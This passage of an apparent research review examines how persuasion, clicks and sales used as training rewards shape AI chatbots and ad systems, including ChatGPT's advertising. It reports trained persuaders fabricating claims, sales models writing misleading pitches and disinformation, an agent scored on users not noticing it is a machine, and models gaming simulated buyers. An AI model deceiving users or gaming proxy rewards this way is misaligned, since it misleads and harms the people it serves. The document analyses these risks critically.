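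Models that made more claims were also less accurate. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
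| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and seven in one designed to be as persuasive as possible.

The false claims may not have been the reason people were persuaded. Telling a large Llama model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, although this was a fairly weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. These results suggest that the errors were a by-product of packing in so much information.

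The increase in claims also explains only part of the reward model's effect. With it, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as better-chosen facts or better wording.

If errors are a by-product, a developer might be able to remove them without losing much persuasiveness. The imitation training gives some support to this, since it raised accuracy by nearly five points and left persuasion about the same. In the courtroom experiments, however, fabrication was associated with greater success. The results may differ because participants in the political study were not told to treat everything they heard as true.

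The timing of the measurement also affects which changes are rewarded. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained. A reward based on opinions at the end of the conversation therefore mostly rewards change that will fade. Using a follow-up survey would favour lasting changes, but these can still be changes towards false beliefs.

### Persuasion that relied on evidence and questions

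Two other training experiments produced more benign tactics. Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for debatable claims, such as those on online debate sites. An AI listener chose one of seven positions, from strongly oppose to strongly support, and the model was rewarded according to how far the listener moved towards support. The table shows the average movement over three rounds of argument.

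| Listener | Before training | After training with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |

The improvement carried over to listeners that the model had not trained with, so it had learned more than how to exploit one listener. Cheng and You classified the tactics that small and large models used and found that evidence, credibility and impact were the most common. The classification cannot show that the arguments were honest, because an invented statistic would still count as evidence.

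Liu and colleagues rewarded changes in the listener's belief after every turn, much as an earlier system, *ToMAP* (2025), had rewarded shifts in the listener's attitude after each argument. They measured belief from the listening model's own probabilities. After each reply, they asked the model three questions in a copy of the conversation, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before, and subtracted the probability of "no" from that of "yes" for each question. The average of the three results, B, lies between −1 and 1, and the reward for a turn is half the change in B.

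For example, if B goes from −0.8 to −0.2, then to −0.4 and finally to 0.6, the three turns earn 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. The total is 0.7, half the change from start to finish. Scoring each turn does not alter the total, but it shows how much each turn contributed, so the second turn receives a penalty even though the conversation ended well.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter chatbot with several versions of the reward and tested each on 120 scenarios from areas such as healthcare, finance and personal relationships. The outcome reward depended on the listener's decision and on an AI judge's score for strategy.

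| Reward | Listener fully accepted the proposal |
|---|---|
| Belief change only | 19.2% |
| Outcome only | 35.8% |
| Outcome plus belief change at half weight | 52.5% |
| Outcome plus belief change at full weight | 30.0% |

Rewarding only belief change made listeners more receptive but gave the chatbot little reason to ask for a decision, and 37.5% of conversations ended in conditional acceptance. Giving belief change a moderate weight added useful information to the outcome reward, but too much weight distracted from that reward. Belief change is therefore an imperfect proxy for getting people to act, even for someone who only wants to persuade.

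The best version learned to ask about the listener's concerns in about 80% of first turns and then propose detailed plans, as a good adviser might. The simulated listener probably encouraged this, because Liu and colleagues had instructed it to become more resistant when the chatbot applied pressure or repeated itself. The AI juror had no such instruction and often yielded to pressure. What a persuader learns depends heavily on how its listener reacts. Neither experiment based the reward on whether agreeing was good for the listener.

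### How well AI listeners and judges stand in for people

Developers use AI listeners because reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, but different models react very differently to persuasion. Before any training, Cheng and You's persuader shifted Mistral 7B's position more than six times as far as Llama 3.1 8B's. Switching the listener changed the results much more than training did. Cheng and You had 45 people review the AI listener's reactions in 149 transcripts, and the reviewers generally found the changes in its position reasonable in direction and size. Their judgments support the listener's plausibility, but don't show whether the same conversations would have persuaded the reviewers themselves.

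*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments with records of which arguments had changed people's minds. Every model tested agreed only slightly with these records. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A chatbot trained to persuade these models may learn to sound authoritative, which could work less well on people than the training results suggest. The models may also give up correct beliefs too readily, a weakness that Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues address in *Learning to persuade exposes how easily LLMs abandon correct beliefs* (2026).

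Cheng, Shen and colleagues tried to make AI listeners more like people by giving them explicit rules for changing their minds. One rule describes someone who underreacts to evidence:

new belief = χ · old belief + (1 − χ) · rational belief

If the old belief is 10%, the evidence justifies 80% and χ is 0.5, this listener moves only to 45%. Large models could follow such rules from instructions alone, but small ones needed extra training. Persuaders that practised on a variety of these listeners achieved 2.5–12% more belief change than those that practised only on rational ones. More realistic listeners would make the experiments more informative, but they would also make the chatbots more persuasive without making them more honest.

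The persuaders in the training experiments were small models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model but did not test much larger ones. Size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checks rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate. Wei and colleagues also cite tests by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from simulated suppliers.

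The counts of fabrication also depend on an AI judge, which in the courtroom experiments was the same model as the juror. Doctoral students recruited by Wei and colleagues agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts on 30 trials, but they saw the verdicts first, which may have swayed them. Those trials also included only untrained prosecutors and prosecutors trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics, not the prosecutors that fabricated most. Moderate errors by the judge would not erase the rise from one fabrication to more than six, though the exact numbers are less certain. The political study's measurements are better supported, because its AI fact-checker's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

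## Using clicks and purchases as the reward

A seller usually wants to change a customer's beliefs only to make a sale, so a developer working for the seller can reward the sale itself. The reward signal is then a conversion (an action the seller wants, such as a purchase, booking or sign-up) or a click that may lead to one. Experiments suggest that training on such data can raise clicks and sales. But purchases are rare and arrive late, and it is seldom clear which reply caused them. A purchase also earns the same reward whether or not the customer needed the product.

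### From a conversation to a training example

A developer can turn sales into training data in five steps:

1. Log each conversation, including the products and prices the chatbot could see.
2. Join the log to later orders, using an identifier for the visitor and a fixed time limit.
3. Assign credit for each sale to the replies that came before it.
4. Build preference pairs from replies that earned more credit and replies that earned less.
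5. Train the chatbot on the pairs, either directly or through a reward model.

The second step can lose most of the data. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a sales agent called Javo, whose training data contained 4.6 million commercial conversations, only 17.4% of which had a recorded outcome. A shopper may chat on a phone and then buy on a laptop or in a shop, in which case the log wrongly shows a lost sale. A short time limit for counting purchases misses slow buyers, while a long one includes purchases unrelated to the chat.

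Even when a purchase is correctly matched to a conversation, the conversation may not have caused it. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a large international shopping site where people who asked a pre-purchase question got either a chatbot or an automatic notice that no help was available. About 6.0% of those who got the notice bought something, compared with 7.3% of those who got the chatbot. Unless the chatbot discouraged some people who would otherwise have bought, about four in five of those who bought after using it would have done so anyway. A developer who rewarded every conversation that preceded a purchase would mostly be rewarding conversations that didn't affect whether the customer bought.

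### Which reply earned the sale

Suppose the laptop owner asks six questions and buys after the sixth answer. The simplest rule gives all six answers equal credit for the sale. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* to train a sales agent at Meituan, a Chinese shopping and delivery company. Under this rule, a bad answer in a successful conversation gets as much reward as a good one, and it takes many conversations to tell the two apart.

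Yang and colleagues also scored each reply with simple rules about repetition, length and tone. Adding the two rewards together causes a problem, because the reward for a sale varies much more than the score for a reply. Suppose their standard deviations are 5 and 0.5, and training rescales the sum to a standard deviation of 1. A reply that is one standard deviation better than average by the rules then gains only 0.1, so training almost ignores the rules. The researchers therefore rescaled each part before adding them:

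A = w₁ · (A_reply − mean) / sd + w₂ · (A_sale − mean) / sd

A_reply and A_sale measure how far each reward exceeded a learned forecast, sd is the standard deviation of each across a batch of training data, and the developer chooses the weights w₁ and w₂.

The agent practised on simulated customers, because practising on real ones was risky and gave little feedback. It sold to 24.4% of them, against 22.9% for an agent trained with GRPO, and repeated itself far less. But a version without the separate rescaling still sold to 24.1%, so most of the extra sales probably came from other parts of the method. The researchers also count a lower "identity detection rate" as an improvement. This seems to mean that fewer customers realised they were talking to a machine, which customers might not consider an improvement.

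Javo's training compared replies from similar points in different conversations. The preferred reply came just before some sign of progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the rejected one came before the customer stalled or left. This method produced 190,000 pairs without requiring a purchase for each one. But customers at similar points can still differ, and almost any reply looks good if the customer has already decided to buy.

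Credit for a sale is easier to assign when a model doesn't choose the words. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, used 11,627 phone calls to train a model that decides when a salesperson should give up on a call. The model doesn't affect the conversation before that point, so the researchers could work out from each recording what giving up after 60 or 90 seconds would have saved or lost. They trained the model to imitate the best decisions, which they found more stable than reinforcement learning. In calls held back for testing, the model would have kept 130 of 132 sales and cut total call time by 36%. A chatbot developer can't evaluate wording this way, because no recording shows how the customer would have reacted to a different reply.

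### How many conversations it takes

A common rule of thumb gives the number of conversations needed to compare two versions of a chatbot:

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of conversations for each version, p is the average of the two conversion rates, and d is the difference between them. With n conversations per version, a test at the usual 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

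If one version sells to 2.0% of shoppers and the other to 2.2%, p is 0.021 and d is 0.002, so each version needs about 82,000 conversations. If the versions get clicks from 10% and 11% of shoppers, each needs about 15,000. The relative improvement is 10% in both cases, but comparing purchases takes more than five times as much data because purchases are rarer. Establishing the difference of 0.3 percentage points between the two versions of Yang and colleagues' agent would take about 300,000 conversations per version.

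Preference pairs have the same problem. Suppose a developer takes one conversation from the 2.0% version and one from the 2.2% version, and prefers whichever ended in a sale. In about 96% of pairs, neither shopper buys or both do, so the pair yields no preference. In the rest, the sale comes from the better version only 52% of the time. A million pairs would yield about 41,000 usable preferences, almost half of them for the worse version. A model can learn from evidence this weak, but only with a lot of it.

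Pooling results helps if many people see the same text. An advertiser may show one ad thousands of times, which gives a fairly steady click-through rate. A chatbot's reply usually depends on everything the customer has said, so often only one person sees it. This pushes chatbot developers towards signals that are more frequent than purchases, such as clicks or stated intentions, even though people often click on or express interest in things they never buy.

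### An ad writer trained on clicks

The largest field test of this approach comes from advertising. At Meta, Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama, a model that rewrites the text of Facebook ads. It is not a chatbot and doesn't talk to the people who see the ads. The advertiser decides whether to use its suggestions.

The reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of human-written ads, each with at least 2,000 views. Click-through rates are still noisy at 2,000 views. If two ads had true rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each had exactly 2,000 views, the better ad would get more clicks only about 64% of the time. The reward model identified the ad with the higher click-through rate in 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

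Jiang and colleagues subtracted a length penalty, α · length(y), from the usual reinforcement learning objective, where length(y) is the number of tokens in the rewritten ad and α sets the penalty for each one. Without it, the model tended to write ads that were too long. The reward kept rising during training, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments to help choose which version of the model to keep.

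In early 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. Over ten weeks, click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the other model). The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so some of the gain may have come from giving Facebook's delivery system more versions to choose from.

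The test shows that a reward model only slightly better than guessing can still be useful when it learns from millions of pairs. Purchases were too rare to use as the reward, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether AdLlama's ads led to more purchases or described the products accurately. An ad that attracted clicks by overstating what a product does would have earned a high reward.

### Misleading pitches for simulated customers

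El and Zou (2025) did check accuracy in *Moloch's Bargain*, although their customers were simulated. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different life stories, who each chose between two pitches for the same product.

The researchers trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. An AI judge then compared new pitches with the product descriptions.

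| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28%, 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91%, 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. The "increase in sales" is actually a win rate 6.3 percentage points above an even split. For election messages, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

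Llama's 14.0% rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%, amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. The judge checked each set of pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's. The increase is too small to separate from the variation between the judge's runs. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more in relative terms, but its pitches barely became more persuasive, so its results don't show much of a trade-off either.

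In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, GPT-4o-mini played customers described by age, income and similar facts. Text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation rate from 2.44% to 3.58%, and its pitches won 57.1% of comparisons.

The direction of the effect varied. El and Zou also trained the models to write social media posts about news stories. With text feedback, the share of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the simulated readers preferred the trained model's posts. Qwen's share rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition allows for such differences between starting models.

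These changes are much smaller than the sixfold rise in fabrication in the courtroom experiments. One likely reason is that training consisted of a single pass through a small set of preferred examples, without reinforcement learning.

Real people also tended to favor the trained pitches. Shown a pitch from each version of Llama, they said the one from the model trained with text feedback would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But they did not buy anything, so they could not find out whether a product matched its pitch. One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

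### A sales agent tested on live websites

Javo is closer to a chatbot that learns from real customers. Its developers started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate the seller's side of past conversations. They then trained it on the 190,000 preference pairs and 34,000 examples of rules, such as never offering a discount the shop has not approved.

From May to September 2026, Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo, or an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface, tools and filters as Javo. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with human staff instead.

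| Comparison | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor, Javo against no agent | +10.0% |
| Revenue per visitor, Javo against GPT-5.2 | +16.9% |
| Conversions among visitors who started a chat, Javo against GPT-5.2 | +21.6% |
| Conversions among visitors who started a chat, Javo against human staff | +0.5% |

These figures need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that runs Javo, and does not claim to have registered the study or obtained independent statistical review or outside ethics approval.

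Oddly, the figures also imply that GPT-5.2 earned about 6% less than no agent, since Javo earned 10.0% more than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2 (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94). A chat window could drive customers away, and the confidence intervals allow for a smaller loss. But the results don't include a comparison between GPT-5.2 and no agent, which a shop considering a general-purpose model would want to see.

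The gain over GPT-5.2 is also hard to reconcile with how few visitors used the agents. Visitors in both groups saw the same thing until they sent a message, and only about 8% sent one, so the whole 16.9% difference in revenue must come from those visitors. If their conversions rose by 21.6% and the average order stayed the same size, the visitors who sent messages would have to account for 78% of all revenue in the GPT-5.2 group. Larger orders could explain part of the gap. The difference predicted in the study plan was only 1–4%.

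Under the plan, Javo could convert up to 10% fewer customers than human staff and still count as no worse. The results section uses a margin of 7% instead, and this change is missing from the list of deviations from the plan. Javo passes either way, since the confidence interval runs from −5.0% to +6.0%. But researchers set such margins in advance so that they can't adjust them after seeing the results.

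Tannenbaum found no sign that the extra sales harmed customers. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% with no agent, and there were 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors with Javo and 0.20 with no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of the Javo messages they checked, compared with 0.56% for GPT-5.2. But Javo had learned rules as well as sales techniques, and a filter checked its statements about prices, discounts and shop policy before customers saw them, so the trial doesn't show what a reward for sales would do without these protections.

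In an offline test, Tannenbaum compared several versions of the model on sales conversations with a simulated customer and on customer-service tasks that require following a shop's policies.

| Version | Sales score, out of 10 | Policy tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Imitation of sellers only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training without the examples of rules | 7.13 | 58% |
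| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |

Without the examples of rules, the model sold slightly better but did worse on the policy tasks than it had before any training. Adding the examples raised its policy score by 15 percentage points and lowered its sales score by only 0.12 points. This is probably the study's most useful result for someone choosing a reward, because it suggests that rewarding progress towards a sale can make a model worse at following rules, and that a developer can prevent this with little loss in sales performance.

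The sales scores are only a rough guide to real sales. Tannenbaum notes that models' scores on this benchmark depended heavily on which simulated customer they faced, with a correlation of only 0.24 between two sets of scores. A second benchmark in the study, *SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), records a purchase when a simulated buyer uses a phrase such as "okay send the link" or agrees soon after the agent mentions a payment link. Buyers did so in 44.4% of the standard conversations, far above the 2.2% conversion rate that Tannenbaum assumed for real websites when planning the trial. A chatbot trained on simulated purchases might mainly learn to get simulated buyers to say the words that count as a purchase.

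### Rewarding a ranking instead of a reply

Purchases can also train a system that never writes to customers. Zhang (2026), in *SalesLoop*, used them to rank potential customers of a car maker, so that salespeople could contact the most promising 10,000 each day. About 1.5% of potential customers placed an order within 30 days. The reward for each one was:

R = y · 1 / log₂(k + 1) · (1 − t/30)

Here y is 1 if the customer bought and 0 otherwise, k is the customer's position in the ranking, and t is the number of days before the purchase. A customer who was ranked first and bought after three days produced a reward of 0.9. The same purchase by a customer ranked 1,000th produced a reward of about 0.09.

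The developers retrained the model every month on the latest results. In a 160-day test with 280 salespeople in two provinces, the retrained model produced 4.7% and 8.7% more sales than the same model without retraining. Although the system handled 16.5 million potential customers, the retrained model was behind in one province for roughly the first 70 days.

Zhang points out that past sales reflect the salesperson's effort as well as the customer's interest. A model trained on those sales may favour people who are easy to reach over people who are likely to buy. A chatbot's sales data have a similar flaw if some customers also talk to staff.

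The bonus for speed would be risky in a chatbot because a chatbot can make customers hurry. It would lose reward if the laptop owner took a week to test the battery. In a ranking, by contrast, a quick purchase suggests that the model identified a keen customer. Advertising systems can use conversions without rewarding the chatbot's replies, as when advertisers in ChatGPT bid for conversions.

### Why returns and ratings miss unnecessary purchases

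A developer might hope to catch bad sales by tracking returns and reviews. Fang and colleagues tracked both for the shopping chatbot. Among 44,614 customers, the chatbot raised sales by 16.3% and the share who bought something by 21.7%. The return rate did not change detectably, and the share of positive reviews rose by 4.5%, although this increase was only borderline significant.

This is encouraging, but it is evidence about adding a chatbot to a shop, not about training one on purchases. The comparison also favored the chatbot, since the other customers got no help. In a separate test, customers served by the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those served by human staff alone, but this difference was also of borderline statistical significance.

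Fang and colleagues could not tell how much the chatbot had informed customers and how much it had persuaded them, because the site did not share the conversations. They also warn that higher sales do not necessarily mean customers are better off, and that people may keep a disappointing product because returning it is too much trouble.

Average return rates can also hide a higher return rate among the buyers the chatbot persuaded, because most buyers would have bought anyway. Suppose the persuaded buyers return 8% of their orders and the others return 4%. Since the persuaded buyers make up about 18% of the total, the overall rate rises from 4.0% to 4.7%. By the formula above, detecting this rise would take about 13,000 buyers in each group, and the study had about 3,000 altogether.

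Javo's trial was far larger, but it counted a rise in the return rate as a failure only if it exceeded 0.5 percentage points. Javo raised conversions by 8.0%, so only about 7% of its buyers were extra. Those buyers could have returned orders at more than twice the rate of other buyers without exceeding the limit. A developer would learn more by estimating the extra buyers' return rate, which is possible if some visitors are randomly given no chatbot.

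### When more sales mean less benefit

Suppose 100 shoppers ask a chatbot about a product, and 30 of them would be better off buying it. Each of those 30 would gain $20 in value from the purchase, while each of the other 70 would lose $30.

| | Honest advice | Pushy advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good purchases | 27 | 29 |
| Bad purchases | 3 | 25 |
| Total sales | 30 | 54 |
| Benefit to shoppers | $450 | −$170 |

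Pushy advice persuades two more people who need the product and 22 more who don't. A reward for sales favours pushy advice by 54 sales to 30, although that advice leaves shoppers worse off as a group.

If a developer compares an honest conversation with a pushy one and prefers whichever led to a sale, the pushy one will be preferred in 73% of the pairs in which exactly one shopper buys. Training on these preferences with β = 0.1 could raise the share of a chatbot's replies that are pushy from 1% to more than 99%, by the same calculation as for raters' tendency to prefer agreement.

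In this example, subtracting returned products from sales would still reward pushy advice more than honest advice. If shoppers return 40% of their bad purchases and none of their good ones, honest advice produces 28.8 net sales and pushy advice produces 44. Pushy advice would produce more net sales even if shoppers returned every bad purchase, because it also leads to two more good sales.

| Bad purchases returned | Net sales, honest advice | Net sales, pushy advice | Penalty per return at which the two tie |
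|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.7 | 51.5 | 10.9 sales |
| 40% | 28.8 | 44.0 | 2.7 sales |
| 100% | 27.0 | 29.0 | 1.1 sales |

At a return rate of 40%, the reward would have to subtract more than 2.7 sales for each return to reverse the ranking. The right penalty depends on what share of unhappy buyers send the product back. To work that out, a seller would need to know not only the number of returns but also how many buyers kept something they didn't need, perhaps from an experiment on how well shoppers choose.

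Refunds make pushy advice less harmful. If a returned product costs the shopper nothing, the total benefit at a return rate of 40% is $130 with pushy advice and $486 with honest advice. Customers are then better off overall with the pushy chatbot than if they had bought nothing, so it would pass a test that made only that comparison. Their total benefit would still be $356 lower than with honest advice.

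## Keeping advertising data apart from the answers

A company that sells ads in a general-purpose chatbot learns which users click and buy. It can use that data to choose ads while training the answer model (the model that writes the replies) on other signals. OpenAI describes ChatGPT this way. In its documents, OpenAI explains in some detail how sales data affect the ads, but says much less about what it keeps out of the answer model's training.

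### How one sale affects the next ad

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first ads on 9 February, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free tier and the low-cost Go subscription. Advertisers at first paid for views. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), dated 5 May, OpenAI added payment per click and said it had recently launched tools for reporting purchases. Campaigns optimised for conversions followed in the summer. By 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), most campaigns used bids based on clicks or outcomes, and the ad business was earning at an annual rate of $1 billion.

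Suppose the laptop owner asks ChatGPT for advice, and it recommends a new battery. A sale could then follow in five steps:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content) and looks for matching ads. A language model trained for this job nominates candidates.
2. Filters remove ads that break the rules or have used up their budget. An auction picks the winner, and the ad appears below the answer.
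3. The user clicks. Buchodi, in *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, examined traffic from consenting users' phones and found four encrypted tokens per ad, which link it to activity on the seller's site.
4. The user buys, and the seller reports the purchase to OpenAI. It can do this through a pixel, which is a piece of code on its web pages, or through the Conversions API, which lets its own servers send the report.
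5. OpenAI's system uses such reports to predict how likely a conversion is, and the prediction helps set the seller's bid in later auctions.

The first two steps come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). According to OpenAI's help page *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, the seller names the most it would pay for a conversion, such as a sale, but pays for clicks or views. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns* uses a bid of $100 as its example. At that bid, if the system predicted that 3% of clicks would lead to a sale, a click would be worth up to $3 to the seller. For campaigns that bid on clicks directly, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends starting at $3 to $5.

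The auction is relevance-weighted and second-price. In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. Weighting by relevance lets a more relevant ad win with a lower bid. OpenAI's guides do not include the weights or the full formula, so the following example uses invented numbers and assumes that both ads are equally likely to attract a click.

| | Laptop shop | Battery shop |
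|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay for a sale | $60 | $10 |
| Predicted chance that a click leads to a sale | 2% | 8% |
| Bid per click | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| Relevance weight | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Auction score (bid × weight) | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The laptop shop wins and pays $1.00 per click, the lowest bid that would have matched the battery shop's score. If later reports lower the laptop shop's predicted chance of a sale to 1.5%, its bid falls to $0.90 and its score to 0.72. The battery shop then wins and pays $0.72 per click.

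ChatGPT could recommend a $90 battery while the ad below the answer promotes an $880 laptop, simply because a laptop sale is worth more to the seller. Conversion data correct one kind of mistake, since an ad that attracts clicks but no buyers will lose auctions, but they cannot show whether the buyer needed a laptop. The ad selector therefore cannot tell needed purchases from unneeded ones, and a chatbot trained on purchases has the same problem. Unlike the chatbot, though, the ad selector can only choose among ads and cannot argue with the user.

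The reports also overstate what the ads achieve. An advertiser who pays per view can count purchases by people who saw the ad but never clicked, and some of those people would have bought anyway. OpenAI is working with outside firms on experiments that compare geographical areas to measure how many sales the ads caused (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). These experiments don't measure whether the extra buyers were satisfied.

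### Training the ad selector and the ad text

A chatbot company could use clicks and sales to train the ad selector, the models that write or edit ad text, or the answer model. OpenAI openly uses them for the ad selector. In May it said that stronger signals help it match ads to people and build systems that respond to "real outcomes rather than impressions alone".

A selector trained this way may learn when people are easiest to sell to. To limit this, OpenAI ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics at launch, and it says its safeguards keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable conversations. But sensitive topics are hard to separate from ordinary ones. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* presents WeightWatchers as a success story because it paid 15.3% less for each new customer than its benchmark for paid search. An ad for a weight-loss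 programme could appear under a recipe without breaking the rule and still reach someone anxious about their weight.

The case is less clear for ad text. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that a new automated process lets OpenAI modify headlines, resize images and translate text to make ads more relevant. EconoTimes adds that a separate model writes a neutral introduction for each ad. OpenAI's guides to conversion campaigns describe using sales data to decide where ads appear, but do not mention using the data to train the models that write this text. If OpenAI did so, it would risk rewarding exaggeration, as Meta did with AdLlama. A "neutral" introduction would need particular care, because readers may take it for OpenAI's own judgment of the product.

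OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, dated 16 September 2026, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, a newer format that falls between an ad and an answer. These agents talk to users who have clicked an ad, and a business sponsors the whole conversation. OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers does not obviously cover what such an agent says, and the business would have good reason to want the agent judged by its sales. Anyone assessing a sponsored agent should treat it like a shop's chatbot and ask what reward it learned from.

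### What the promise about answers covers

OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Asad Awan, an OpenAI executive, told reporters in May that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

The narrowest reading of these statements is that the ad under an answer does not change the words of that answer. A broader reading is that clicks, purchases and dismissed ads never enter the answer model's training data. The broadest is that ad revenue plays no part in deciding which answer model to train or release. The wording of the launch promise best fits the narrowest reading. Awan mentions the model itself, which comes closer to the second reading, but does not specify what data the model learns from.

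OpenAI does not say in the launch post, the May and August announcements or the three guides for advertisers whether it may train the answer model on interactions with ads. That omission is not evidence that it does. Readers could check OpenAI's privacy policy and data-use terms for a statement that specifically addresses training answer models on ad interactions. A general promise to keep conversations private from advertisers would not settle the question, because it restricts what advertisers receive and not what OpenAI does with the data it holds.

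Data do flow the other way, from the chatbot to the ad system, which can use the current conversation, past interactions with ads and, depending on the user's settings, past chats and memory. The seller's site then reports purchases to OpenAI. Advertisers receive only totals, so OpenAI can see much more of the path from question to purchase than they can.

OpenAI gives the clearest technical account in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, listed on its *Engineering* news page under 21 October 2026. Osmundson (2026) reported on it the next day in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describing a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns. EconoTimes explains that the services, models and code for ads are separate from those that generate answers, so a failure in the ad system does not delay a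 reply.

This design makes it harder for an ad to alter an answer while the chatbot is generating it. It is weaker evidence that advertising data stays out of training, which happens earlier and could draw on logs from any part of the product. AI Beat (2026) reports that ads reach the browser in the same data stream as the answer, but this doesn't count against OpenAI, because two systems can share a delivery channel without sharing a model or training data.

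"Advertising data" needs a precise definition because some cases are borderline. For example, a user might click an ad for a laptop, return to ChatGPT and ask whether the laptop is a good buy. If OpenAI trains on that conversation, it does not use the record of the click. But the ad prompted the question, and a thumbs-up from the user may reflect how well the answer supported a choice the ad had already suggested.

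### Commercial pressure without a data link

Even complete separation of the data would not keep commercial pressure out of the answers, because people would still decide which models to build and release. The routes below are possible but have not been established for ChatGPT.

Ad revenue could shape an answer model even if no ad data entered its training, because the company could use revenue to choose between finished versions. This is best-of-n selection with ad revenue as the reward. Suppose a company tests ten versions and keeps the one that earns the most from ads. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a version's tendency to steer conversations towards shopping has a correlation of 0.5 with its ad revenue, and both are normally distributed, the chosen version would on average be 0.77 standard deviations above the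 mean in steering towards shopping.

Shared engagement metrics could have a similar effect even if the team that trains the answer model never sees revenue figures. Longer conversations offer more places to show ads, so a team that releases whichever version keeps people chatting would tend to raise ad revenue too, though it might sincerely believe it was measuring usefulness. OpenAI relied partly on usage when it tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, before ChatGPT carried any ads, so this weakness does not depend on advertising, although advertising gives a company another reason to tolerate it.

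Some topics also bring in more advertising revenue than others. If a company can show ads beside questions about holidays but not beside questions about mental health, it gains more from improving its holiday advice. It might also prefer follow-up suggestions that lead from a general question to a product. Over time, the chatbot could steer more conversations towards a purchase, even if each answer remained accurate and favoured no brand.

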